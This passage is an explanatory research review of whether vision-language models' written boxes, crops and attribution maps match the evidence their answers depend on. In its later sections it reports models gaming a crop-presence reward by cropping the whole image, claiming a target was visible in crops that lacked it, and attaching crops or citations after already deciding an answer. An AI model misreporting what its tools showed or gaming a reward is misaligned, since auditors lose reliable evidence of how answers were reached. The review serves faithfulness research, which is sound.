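In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) measured how well models answer when finding the object is no longer a problem. Their benchmark uses crowded scenes, with an average of about 48 other objects of the same kind around each target. Most of the questions are multiple-choice and are about an attribute of one object, identified by a long description, such as a bottle with a blue handle on the top shelf of the rightmost rack. On real photographs, the best model answered 52.8% of these correctly, and people answered 89.3%. Always choosing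 the most common answer would score 34.3%.

The researchers then took a subset of 800 questions and replaced the description with a box or outline drawn on the target. Every model improved, by 6.0 to 25.5 percentage points (15.5 on average), with larger gains where the original description was more complicated. But even with the correct object marked, no model answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly.

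The result makes it risky to treat a correct location as proof of a correct reading, although the tester, not the model, chose the location, and drawing on the picture may itself interfere with the answer. Mundra and colleagues also had models locate the target themselves, either by choosing among boxes already drawn on the image or by writing coordinates. The two methods gave such different results that the team decided not to make locating the target a required step in the benchmark.

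The models got details wrong more often than categories. In the original test with descriptions, they got a pillow's type wrong 26% of the time and its colour wrong 78% of the time. Part of this difference may come from the models picking the wrong pillow, since neighbouring pillows are often the same type but not the same colour. A model that picks the wrong pillow can therefore still get the type right by luck.

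In another experiment, a model first wrote coordinates for the region it selected as relevant. Software cropped the image to that region, and the model then answered using the crop. All seven models tested improved, by between 0.9 and 16.9 points. Wu and colleagues had found that writing a box first usually made answers worse, but their models got back only the coordinates, not an enlarged image. The benefit may therefore come as much from the enlarged view or the second attempt as from choosing a region.

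## Do the boxes agree with attribution maps?

An attribution map can help an auditor check a box, because the model doesn't write the map. If the map for the answer "red" is brightest over the cup the model boxed, the auditor has some reason to think the cup mattered to the answer. But different methods produce different maps for the same answer, so the auditor first needs to know which maps to trust.

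### How software makes a map

Attention maps are made from weights inside the language model. As the model computes the vector for each token, it draws on the vectors of earlier tokens through components called attention heads. A model with seven billion parameters has roughly a thousand heads, and each one gives every earlier token a weight. Software lays out the weights on the visual tokens as a grid over the picture. This takes very little compute, but every layer gives a different grid, so somebody has to choose one layer or combine several.

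Gradient maps show how much the probability of an answer would change if part of the input changed very slightly. One version, integrated gradients, adds up these effects over small steps from a blank image to the real one. Other versions use gradients to reweight the model's attention. All need access to the model's internals.

Occlusion uses only the model's output. Software covers one part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. An 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs, one for each covered cell and one for the intact image.

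### Testing a map by deletion and insertion

Each method ranks the parts of an image by importance to the model's response, and researchers check the ranking with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes the top-ranked parts first and tracks the probability of the original response. An insertion test starts with the image removed and tracks the same probability while restoring the top-ranked parts first. The score is the area under the probability curve, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

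To get a single number for a response of many tokens, *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. For a response of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, that is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

A random ranking should score about the same on the insertion and deletion tests, because either way the model receives a random selection of parts at every step. When InternVL3.5 wrote captions, the gradient method LLaVA-CAM scored 0.612 on insertion and 0.624 on deletion, so its ranking was apparently no better than chance.

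Those figures come from *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced EAGLE, a method that scored 0.767 and 0.465. EAGLE divides the image into regions and ranks them one at a time. At each step, it adds the region that does most to make the response probable when only the chosen regions are visible and improbable when they are missing. EAGLE scores well partly because it chooses regions to optimize what the two tests measure. It is also slow, since ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 runs by the paper's formula.

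### Why the methods disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the party table, the red cup and its reflection in the mirror both show the colour, so covering one of them changes little. Occlusion therefore gives both a low score, because it measures whether a part is necessary given the rest of the picture. A method that shows the model one part at a time would give both a high score, because it measures whether each part is sufficient alone.

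An attention weight measures how much the model drew on a position, not how this affected the answer. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) found that attention also leans towards the border of the image, which distorts any map made from it. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three small models, the sharpness of the attention had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the attention was still relevant.

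Attention can make a good attribution map when developers train a component for that purpose. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a trained "visual grounder" that selects regions by attention. Masking those regions cut accuracy on a visual search test from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

Models that reason before answering cause another problem, because evidence can influence the answer through the intermediate words. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a police officer's cap affected the response partly through the words "wearing" and "badge". Counting only direct contributions to the response ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest indirect path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. A map of direct contributions alone would not have highlighted the cap,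 so a correct box around it would have looked unsupported.

### AnswerMap and the model's own point

In September 2026, researchers in Saudi Arabia and England tested maps against points that the model itself had written. *AnswerMap* (2026) also introduces a new kind of map, which works as follows:

1. Software cuts the image into eight horizontal strips and, separately, eight vertical ones.
2. It shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in the query is present.
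3. It records the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together.
4. For each cell of the 8 by 8 grid, it multiplies the value for the cell's row by the value for its column.

If the third row scores 0.9 and the second column scores 0.8, the cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column that scores 0.1 gets 0.09. The map takes 16 questions, compared with 65 runs for occlusion. The method needs only the probabilities of the first token, so the researchers could also run it on GPT-6 Sol, a closed model, through OpenAI's interface.

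Multiplying rows by columns highlights some wrong cells when two objects match the query. If one cup is at the top left and another is at the bottom right, the cells at the top right and bottom left are highlighted too. A second version combines a three-strip grid with a five-strip grid, which also takes 16 questions. Its wider strips give the model more context for each answer.

For the pointing test, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point at the objects described by 800 referring expressions from RefCOCOg. They calculated an AUC, the probability that an attribution map ranks the cell containing the model's point above a random cell, where 0.5 is chance. For the deletion test, they greyed out the map's eight brightest cells, an eighth of the image, and counted how many correct answers changed. The questions came from TextVQA, which is about text in photographs, and GQA, which is about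 objects and their relations.

| Map | AUC at the model's point, RefCOCOg | Correct answers changed, TextVQA | Correct answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, three and five strips | 0.85 | 52.3% | Not reported |
| AnswerMap, eight strips | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Gradient relevancy | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
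| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did worse than chance on the pointing test, even though the researchers picked its best layer partly using the same examples. They explain that much of the attention goes to "sink" tokens whatever the query. This result doesn't hold for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the best attention layer reached 0.63 and was the strongest of the older methods.

Occlusion came close to AnswerMap on deletion, and was within a percentage point of it on the three other models tested. AnswerMap's clear advantages over occlusion are therefore that it matches the model's point better and needs less compute.

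Like other tests on referring expressions, the pointing test is about finding a named object. The strip questions and the pointing request contain the same phrase, such as "the red cup". A match shows that the model gives the same location for the cup when asked in two ways, but it doesn't show that the model based an answer on the cup. The deletion test involves answers, but the model cited no region in that test. Neither test compares a region cited as evidence with an attribution map for the answer it supposedly supports.

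The deletion test is also flawed, because a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model has lost its evidence. Some TextVQA answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the entire image, so the model evidently didn't need it. Yet greying out AnswerMap's region changed 22.0% of those answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. Perhaps a grey patch over the relevant text misleads the model in a way that removing the whole image doesn't.

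### How a model computes a box

A box should match the answer's attribution map only if the model derives the box and the answer from the same part of the image. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, traced how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 locate and name objects in everyday photographs. They kept only the 2,248 objects that the models recognized in the original photograph but not after software had painted them out, which excluded objects the models had guessed from the surroundings.

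They then replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token that carries no information specific to the image. The table shows the results for InternVL3.5. The location score is the percentage of boxes that pass an IoU threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Visual tokens replaced | Location score | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 83.3% |
| The object's interior, leaving its edge | 72.4 | 81.9% |
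| The whole object | 11.3 | 33.2% |
| The object and a ring around it | 3.8 | 23.7% |
| Top 16% by integrated gradients | 16.2 | 71.0% |
| Random 16% | 70.5 | 83.0% |

Both tasks depend heavily on the object's tokens, but the model can still do either one without the tokens from the middle of the object. The row for integrated gradients shows how a map can mislead. The researchers computed a separate ranking for each task. For boxes, the top-ranked tokens mattered almost as much as the object's own. For names, they mattered far less. Replacing them lowered the score by 12 points, while replacing the object's tokens, which are fewer, lowered it by 50. A gradient map of the word "cup" could therefore disagree with a good box because the map missed much of the cup.

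Next, Schaumlöffel and colleagues enlarged objects by copying random tokens from inside an object into the ring around it, so that an eye might end up below a mouth. The model's boxes grew to match. The researchers conclude that the extent of the object's tokens determines the box, regardless of how the tokens are arranged.

The claim that the arrangement of tokens within an object hardly matters is convincing for LLaVA, whose location score dropped by at most 1.8 points when the researchers shuffled those tokens, but not for InternVL3.5, whose score fell from 72.6 to 37.7. Arrangement barely affected how well any of the models named objects. When the researchers shuffled all the visual tokens in the image, InternVL3.5 still named 81.2% of the objects, but its location score fell to 4.7.

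To find the attention heads responsible for locating and naming objects, the researchers ran each model on 50 pairs of images, one with the object and one without. They copied the output of a single head from the run with the object into the run without it and measured how much of the lost performance came back. In each LLaVA model, only two of the ten most important heads for locating were also among the top ten for naming, and in InternVL3.5 only one was.

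The two sets of heads are less separate than this suggests. In LLaVA-7B, 20 of the 50 most important heads for naming were also among the top 50 for locating. The model has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated lists of 50 would share two or three. Switching off the heads most important for naming also made the model much worse at locating. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies the object and then works out its extent with some additional, specialized heads. If so, a box is connected to the name it comes with, but the experiments did not test whether it is similarly connected to an answer such as "red".

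### Can a model answer "left or right" without a good box?

Questions about where things are would seem to need boxes most. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 614 staged photographs of two objects, such as one household item to the left of another. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about how the objects were arranged and also wrote a box for each object.

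Replacing one object's tokens with average ones lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's location score for that object from 84.5 to 19.6, but lowered its accuracy on the spatial questions only from 96.1% to 94.8%. When the replaced area extended one token beyond the object's outline, the location score fell to 2.6 and accuracy to 89.7%. The model evidently does not rely on precise boxes to answer these questions.

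The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the model needs the objects' rough locations. Replacing an object's tokens leaves a patch of identical vectors in the object's shape, which could still show that something was there. The other object also remained intact, and in a picture of only two objects its position may be enough to infer the answer. When Liu and colleagues instead blocked the model from using the object's positions in any layer, the spatial answers also got worse.

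The finding also rests mainly on one model. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8% on the spatial questions, about the same as guessing, so its stable accuracy is uninformative. The larger LLaVA reached only 40.2%.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the top 50 heads for locating objects and the top 50 for spatial answers had three in common, close to the number expected by chance, although two of those three ranked in the top ten for both tasks. Switching off the locating heads also hurt the spatial answers, so the two tasks must share some processing. For the party table, this means a model could correctly answer that the cup is left of the lamp but box the cup badly, or box it well but answer wrongly, without either result being due to chance.

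### Evidence from medical images

Medical datasets often include regions marked by experts. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 13,962 medical images with such regions to examine the attention of eight medical models. GPT-4 wrote questions about each region, and clinicians reviewed the questions.

The main measure was an attention ratio, the attention inside the marked box divided by the average for boxes of that size. If a box covers 10% of the image and gets 30% of the attention, the ratio is 3. To remove attention unrelated to the question, Liu and colleagues normalized each map using the map for a general request to describe the image.

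In most layers, all eight models' attention matched the marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. LLaVA-1.5, a general model, showed the same gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to ground their medical answers in the relevant regions. They chose attention because gradients and occlusion would have required too much computation at this scale, but attention did poorly in *AnswerMap*, so the maps may explain part of the gap. Suppressing attention to irrelevant areas improved accuracy on six medical benchmarks, which supports their conclusion.

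*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first checked which regions mattered to the model. It asked six open models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding and kept the correct answers. The answer then had to change when an image editor removed the finding from the region experts had marked, and stay the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

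Few answers passed all the checks. On ImaGenome, one of three X-ray datasets, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, but only 3.0% of the questions passed. MedGemma-4B, a medical version, answered 57.9% correctly, and 19.9% passed. The questions came from findings that experts had marked as present, so "yes" was presumably always correct, and a model inclined to say "yes" would do well without using the image much. Other answers may have failed because the evidence was spread out. For example, an enlarged heart is judged by the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's, which no single region shows.

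Xiong and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods with the verified regions for the answers that passed. One method was to ask the model for a box around the evidence for its answer, which makes the study a rare direct test of cited boxes. The table shows the average IoU, as a percentage, for some of the methods when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
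|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes written by the model | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Best attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention must have marked almost the entire X-ray, because its recall (the share of the verified region that it covered) was practically 100% on all three datasets and its precision was no higher than its IoU. Its row is therefore a useful baseline for what a box around the whole picture would score. On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, every method except MedFocus scored below this baseline.

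MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, is a form of occlusion that covers anatomical regions, such as a lung or the outline of the heart, instead of squares. It probably has an advantage on the benchmark because the benchmark's ground truth is also defined by removing a region and checking whether the output changes.

The models' own boxes overlapped very little with the regions that had been shown to affect their answers. Mismatched coordinates may explain some of this, because the prompt didn't specify a scale and the six models come from families that use different ones. When the models described the evidence in words and separate software outlined it, the IoU on ImaGenome rose from 8.2 to 37.6. But that is slightly below the score for marking everything, so the words didn't identify the evidence precisely either.

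### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a model answers "red" and boxes the cup, but the map for the answer is brightest over the tablecloth. The map may be wrong. *AnswerMap* also compares written points and maps with the annotated boxes in RefCOCOg. Qwen3-VL-4B's points fell inside the right box 94.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the weighted average location on its AnswerMap and 40.0% for the attention map, which was no better than always choosing the centre of the image. When a model points this accurately, a mismatch is more likely to come from an error in the map.

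When a weaker model's point or box disagrees with its attribution map, the point or box is the first thing to doubt. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, pointed to the right object in 46.7% of cases, compared with 57.7% for its AnswerMap. However, software could not read a point in 30% of the model's replies, and these counted as misses. About two thirds of the readable points were therefore right, so the map's advantage may come entirely from the replies without a readable point.

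The map and the box may also both be right when they disagree. Qwen2.5-VL could still answer spatial questions after losing information it needed to produce boxes, so a faithful map of such an answer could highlight the general layout while the box fits the cup exactly. The model would then have used partly different computations for the answer and the box, and improving the map or the box would not make them match.

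An auditor can partly separate these cases. They can look at the picture to see whether the box is on the cup, then delete the map's brightest region and ask the question again, which gives some evidence of whether that region mattered to the answer. If the box is on the cup and the deletion changes the answer, the most plausible explanation is that the box and the answer came from different paths. Changing the part of the image inside the box would test the box more directly than any map can.

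A model can answer incorrectly even when its box matches the attribution map, just as it can when the box is correct. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where the attention was on the correct region but the text gave the wrong attribute. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that this kind of failure is widespread, with the deeper layers often attending to the right evidence even when the model answers incorrectly.

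Developers can also train a model to produce matches without making its references more exact, because a large box, such as one around the whole party table, would match almost any map. Berger and colleagues trained models to align their attention with the regions mentioned in their reasoning. This improved results on other tasks, and the models did attend more to the mentioned regions when the text stayed the same. But they adapted mainly by changing the text to suit their existing attention, writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions.

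## Does the answer depend on the region the model cites?

In an intervention, a researcher changes only one region of the image and checks whether the model's answer changes, for example by repainting the boxed cup at the party table and asking the question again. Deletion tests of attribution maps use the same idea, except that the region comes from the map instead of from the model's own citation.

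### Changing one region and nothing else

Editing a picture can change an answer even if the edit removes nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to redraw 500 pictures while preserving their content. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in 3.6% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object from the same pictures. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures rose to 8.0% and 13.8%.

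A test of whether an answer depends on a region needs a control, usually the same change made to an equally large region elsewhere. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports such a test on V*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Qwen3.5-4B answered 43.5% of the questions correctly with the annotated evidence masked, and about 82% with an equal area masked elsewhere. On a second benchmark, TreeBench, the difference was only 12.6 points. Across both benchmarks, the difference was 27.6 points for the smallest regions and 13.7 for the largest.

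These answers depended on the right region. But the boxes came from the datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have cited the same regions itself.

How the region is changed also matters. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, point out that a blurred object may still be recognizable, while a block of colour adds something new that may confuse the model. They instead had an image generator replace the object with something else. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) notes that removing the region's visual tokens can leave traces of the region, because the image encoder may already have mixed information across patches.

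### Boxes that fetch a crop

Some boxes are only text in the model's output, while others are instructions that the model writes to a tool partway through its reasoning. The tool crops and enlarges the boxed region, and the model receives the crop as new visual tokens before it continues. Most experiments on whether the answer depends on the cited region study these crops, because researchers can swap a crop without changing the original image.

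In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with misplaced crops. They shifted and resized each crop's box at random, keeping its IoU with the original below a threshold such as 0.1. In a separate test, they kept the original crops and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the model's written reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. HR-Bench contains questions about very high-resolution images.

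| Model | Benchmark | Crops moved | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −0.8 | −13.3 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | +0.1 | −9.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −0.6 | −3.2 |

All the drops from text mistakes were statistically significant, and none of the changes from moving crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the target inside them, changed accuracy on V* by at most about one point.

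The comparison between text and crops is somewhat unfair. GPT-4o had to insert one of the wrong answer options, so the edited text supported a particular wrong answer, whereas a crop of bare tablecloth doesn't support any answer. A closer match would be a crop in which the red cup had been recolored green.

Many of the original crops were also of little use. On V*, GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone in 59.4% of cases for DeepEyes and 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. Swapping one useless crop for another should make no difference. But more than half of DeepEyes' crops were good enough to answer from, and moving them all lowered its score by only about one point, so DeepEyes can't have relied on them much.

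Liu and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for including crops in their reasoning, whatever the crops showed. A model could therefore earn the reward with an irrelevant crop and work out the answer from the text of its reasoning.

### Rewarding crops that contain the evidence

Their remedy is a reward for crops that are sufficient for the answer and contain little else. The total reward is:

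accuracy + format + 0.5 × *s* × *m*

Here *s* is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term *m* rewards small crops. It is the average number of visual tokens from crops per response, taken over a group of responses to the same question, divided by the number in this response. It is capped at 2. If the group averages 150 tokens and a response with a sufficient crop uses 100, *m* is 1.5 and the bonus is 0.75.

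The size term proved necessary. Without it, the model learned to "crop" the entire image, and did so twice per question.

The reward greatly improved the crops' contents. On V*, GPT-4o could now answer from the crops alone in 75.9% of cases. When Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with other rewards, this figure was 28.8% for a reward based only on accuracy and format, and 7.9% for Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which encourages zooming. This is good evidence that rewarding the mere presence of crops makes their contents worse.

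The answers' dependence on the cited region improved much less. Moving the new model's crops lowered its accuracy by a statistically significant 3.7 points on V*, but the drops of 0.6 and 1.7 points on the two versions of HR-Bench were not significant. Mistakes in the text now lower its accuracy by about 17 to 18 points on each benchmark. The reward is based on whether another model could answer from the crop, so it measures whether the crop supports the answer, not whether the answer depends on the crop.

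### An audit with random crops

In August 2026, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, published a larger audit of six open models on five benchmarks. They intervened at three levels:

1. They compared each model's accuracy with and without the cropping tool.
2. They replaced every crop the model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the image.
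3. They replaced a single crop and measured how the model's preference among the answer options changed.

At the second level, the model could respond to the wrong crops by asking for more. The researchers did not replay the original reasoning with new crops, because text written after a good crop could reveal what the crop had shown. The table gives percentage accuracy on V*.

| Model | No cropping | Own crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
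|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | Not tested |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | Not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | Not tested |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |

DeepEyes did just as well with random crops, or with no crops, as with the crops it chose. Thyme's result is weaker evidence because the model requested only about one crop per ten questions.

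The other three models' accuracy collapsed, but partly because they kept requesting new crops, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When Mini-o3 received a random crop instead of the glove it was looking for, it wrote "it seems I missed it" and tried another box. Qwen3-VL-8B went from an average of 1.1 crops per question to 6.5, and 59.2% of its runs reached the limit of 12.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, this time forcing the model to answer once it reached the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose to 73.0%, so most of its original drop came from missing answers. This accuracy was still 18.1 points lower than with the model's own crops, a gap the researchers attribute to lost evidence.

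Lost evidence explains only part of the gap. Without any crops, the same model scored 84.2%, which is 6.9 points below its score with good crops. The random crops must account for the remaining 11.2 points, perhaps by misleading the model or filling its context with failed attempts. The crops therefore affected the answers, unlike in DeepEyes.

The type of replacement crop also mattered. With plain black crops and no forced answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, twice its score with random crops. In one example, when asked about a glove's material, it treated the black crop as a technical fault and went back to the original image. DeepEyes, which received random noise for the same question, had already suggested rubber before zooming in "to confirm its material", and afterwards it described the glove as if the crop had shown it.

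### What a single crop contributes

For the third level, the researchers subtracted the probability of the most probable wrong option from that of the correct option. They did this after the real crop and again after a random crop, with the preceding text unchanged. The real crop's contribution is the first result minus the second. For example, if the correct option leads by 0.5 after the real crop and by 0.1 after a random one, the real crop contributed 0.4.

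| Model | Average contribution | Crops with almost no effect (under 0.01) | Crops requested when the gap was already above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

Measuring confidence before and after a crop isn't enough to show that the crop helped. DeepEyes' gap widened by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. Wang and colleagues conclude that requesting a crop can strengthen an answer regardless of what the crop contains.

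Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's crop requests came when it already strongly favoured the correct answer, so those crops could contribute little. When it was less sure, the average contribution was 0.55. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the average was −0.20, meaning that the real crops pushed the model away from the correct option and could themselves cause the error.

The researchers also sorted whole runs by how the model used its crops. For Qwen3-VL-8B, only 20.9% of runs had a useful crop and no sign of excessive cropping, but these runs accounted for all of the accuracy gained from the tool. In another 70.7%, the model was already almost certain or no crop helped. Across three models, the final answer came before any crop request in about 58% of runs in this second group, compared with about 28% in the first. These early answers resemble the citations that Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalized,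 where the model reaches an answer and then attaches a source.

The single-crop measure requires the model's token probabilities and control over the crops the model receives, so Wang and colleagues could not apply it to closed models. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 use their crops any better than the tested models do.

### Why a model might ignore its crops

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether models correctly describe what a crop contains. They replaced a model's first crop on V* with either one centred on the target or a random one without it, then read what the model wrote next. DeepEyes reported the target as present in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it, and Pixel-Reasoner did so in 56.9%. CodeV, which was rewarded in training for zooming in on the right region,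 made the opposite mistake and reported the target as absent from 87.9% of the crops that contained it. Rewarding a model for cropping the right region evidently doesn't ensure that it describes the crop correctly.

The researchers also repeated DeepEyes' training to see how the problem developed. At the start, the model reported the target in 51.7% of the crops that didn't contain it, and by the end it did so in all of them. Meanwhile, its accuracy without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is training on questions the model can answer without zooming. It gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not it reads the crop, and as it improves, it needs the crop for fewer questions.

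Their solution is to keep measuring the current model's accuracy on questions with the whole image alone and with the correct crop added, and to train on a question only if the crop raises accuracy by some minimum amount. They also reward the model for answering correctly without zooming when it doesn't need to zoom. The resulting model correctly recognized whether the target was in the crop 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started with.

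This explanation fits the one from Liu and colleagues, since a reward for using crops does the most harm when the questions don't require them. But the recognition test measures what the model writes about a crop, which is not quite the same as what its answer depends on.

### Boxes written before a diagnosis

In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied boxes that are only text. Doctors marked abnormal regions on about 12,000 brain scan images, described and graded what they saw, and gave a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia. The researchers trained a medical model, ExGra-Med, to write all of this in the same order, with the boxes first, so the boxes could influence everything that followed.

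The trained model diagnosed 60.4% of the test images correctly. Its own boxes were poor, with an average IoU of about 0.25, but when the researchers supplied the correct boxes, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. When they also supplied the correct descriptions, it rose to 99%. The diagnosis therefore depended heavily on the description, which is unsurprising if the description nearly states the diagnosis. The model apparently made little use of the coordinates when writing that description.

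The model could use the correct boxes when they were drawn on the scan. Its accuracy was then 73%, compared with 62% when the boxes were given as numbers.

Le-Duc and colleagues also changed the boxes used in training. Accuracy was 55.4% with boxes taken from other images and 44.4% with no boxes. Boxes from the wrong images therefore recovered 11 of the 16 points lost by removing boxes, so much of the benefit didn't require each box to fit its own image, possibly because brain scans look alike and a box from one patient may still land near the right structure in another. The researchers nevertheless take these results as evidence that accurate boxes matter. The test images come from just nine patients, so small differences are uncertain.

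These experiments changed the coordinates and kept the scan the same, so they show how much the later text depends on the coordinates, but not whether the diagnosis depends on the region they mark. A model could ignore its own coordinates and still base its diagnosis on that region.

### When the answer stays the same

Swapping a crop has a similar limitation, because the model still has the whole image. If DeepEyes receives a crop of the tablecloth instead of the cup and still answers "red", its answer didn't depend on the enlarged view, but it may still have depended on the cup in the full image.

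On V*, DeepEyes is as accurate without crops as with them, so it must get most of its correct answers from the full image or by guessing. The masking experiment with Qwen3.5-4B suggests that guessing isn't enough to answer many of these questions. DeepEyes may well depend on the regions it should be citing, even though the crops it requests add almost nothing to its accuracy. If so, its boxes might still be useful to an auditor.

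To rule this out, a researcher would have to blank the region in the original image as well as in the crop. If the answer stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that it didn't depend on the region. Even so, the image might contain a second copy of the evidence, such as the cup's reflection in the mirror.

### Blank the box and ask again

A box that is only text can be tested directly:

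1. Ask the question and record the answer and the box.
2. Blank out the contents of the box and ask again in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.
3. Restore the image, blank out a region of the same size elsewhere and ask a third time.
4. Repeat this over many questions and compare how often the answer changes in steps 2 and 3.

If 60% of a model's answers change when the region it cites is blanked out, and 10% change when a different region is blanked out, the 50-point difference estimates how much more the answers depend on the cited regions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses nearly the same measure, but with boxes drawn by radiologists instead of the model. One of its control regions is the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest, which should contain similar anatomy. Another is a far corner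 of the image, although in 11 cases the radiologist's box was so wide that it overlapped the corner region. Very large boxes drawn by a model would cause the same overlap, and blanking out most of an image would change many answers anyway.

No published study appears to have run this test on the boxes that a model writes for its own answers. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) instead masks regions that a dataset marks as important, and *Decompose, Look, and Reason* masks regions that a model's trained attention selects. Xiong and colleagues found little overlap between written boxes on chest X-rays and regions that had been shown to affect the answer, but they did not mask the written boxes.

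Jojic and colleagues searched for regions whose replacement made two models less confident in the correct answer, and found them for 2,019 of 5,000 questions. They also gave Qwen3-VL and two other models the correct answer and had them write boxes around the relevant evidence. When they compared the two kinds of region as training material, only the regions found by replacement consistently improved the trained models, which suggests that the written boxes often marked different regions.

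*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* ran a comparable test on explanations in words. It removed one object from each picture and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the object more often when removing it had a larger effect on the answer. Averaged over eight models, the correlation on one dataset was 0.30 when the model answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.20 when it reasoned first. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that an explanation written after the answer isn't necessarily a worse guide to what affected it than reasoning written beforehand. It is unknown whether the same is true of boxes. The experiment would need only an image editor and three questions per box, and it would work on closed models too.

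## Can software use the boxes to catch errors?

An auditor with thousands of answers can't look at every box, so software that flags likely errors would help. Most methods detect wrong boxes rather than wrong answers, and a right answer often comes with a wrong box. Some methods need access to the model's internals, so they work only for someone running an open model, while others need only its outputs.

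### Why the model's own probability says little

Software could average the log-probabilities that a model gave to each box's coordinate tokens and flag boxes with a low average as suspect.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, tested this check on six open models with 1,200 referring expressions from RefCOCOg. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct box. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The average log-probability reached only 0.61 to 0.67 across the models.

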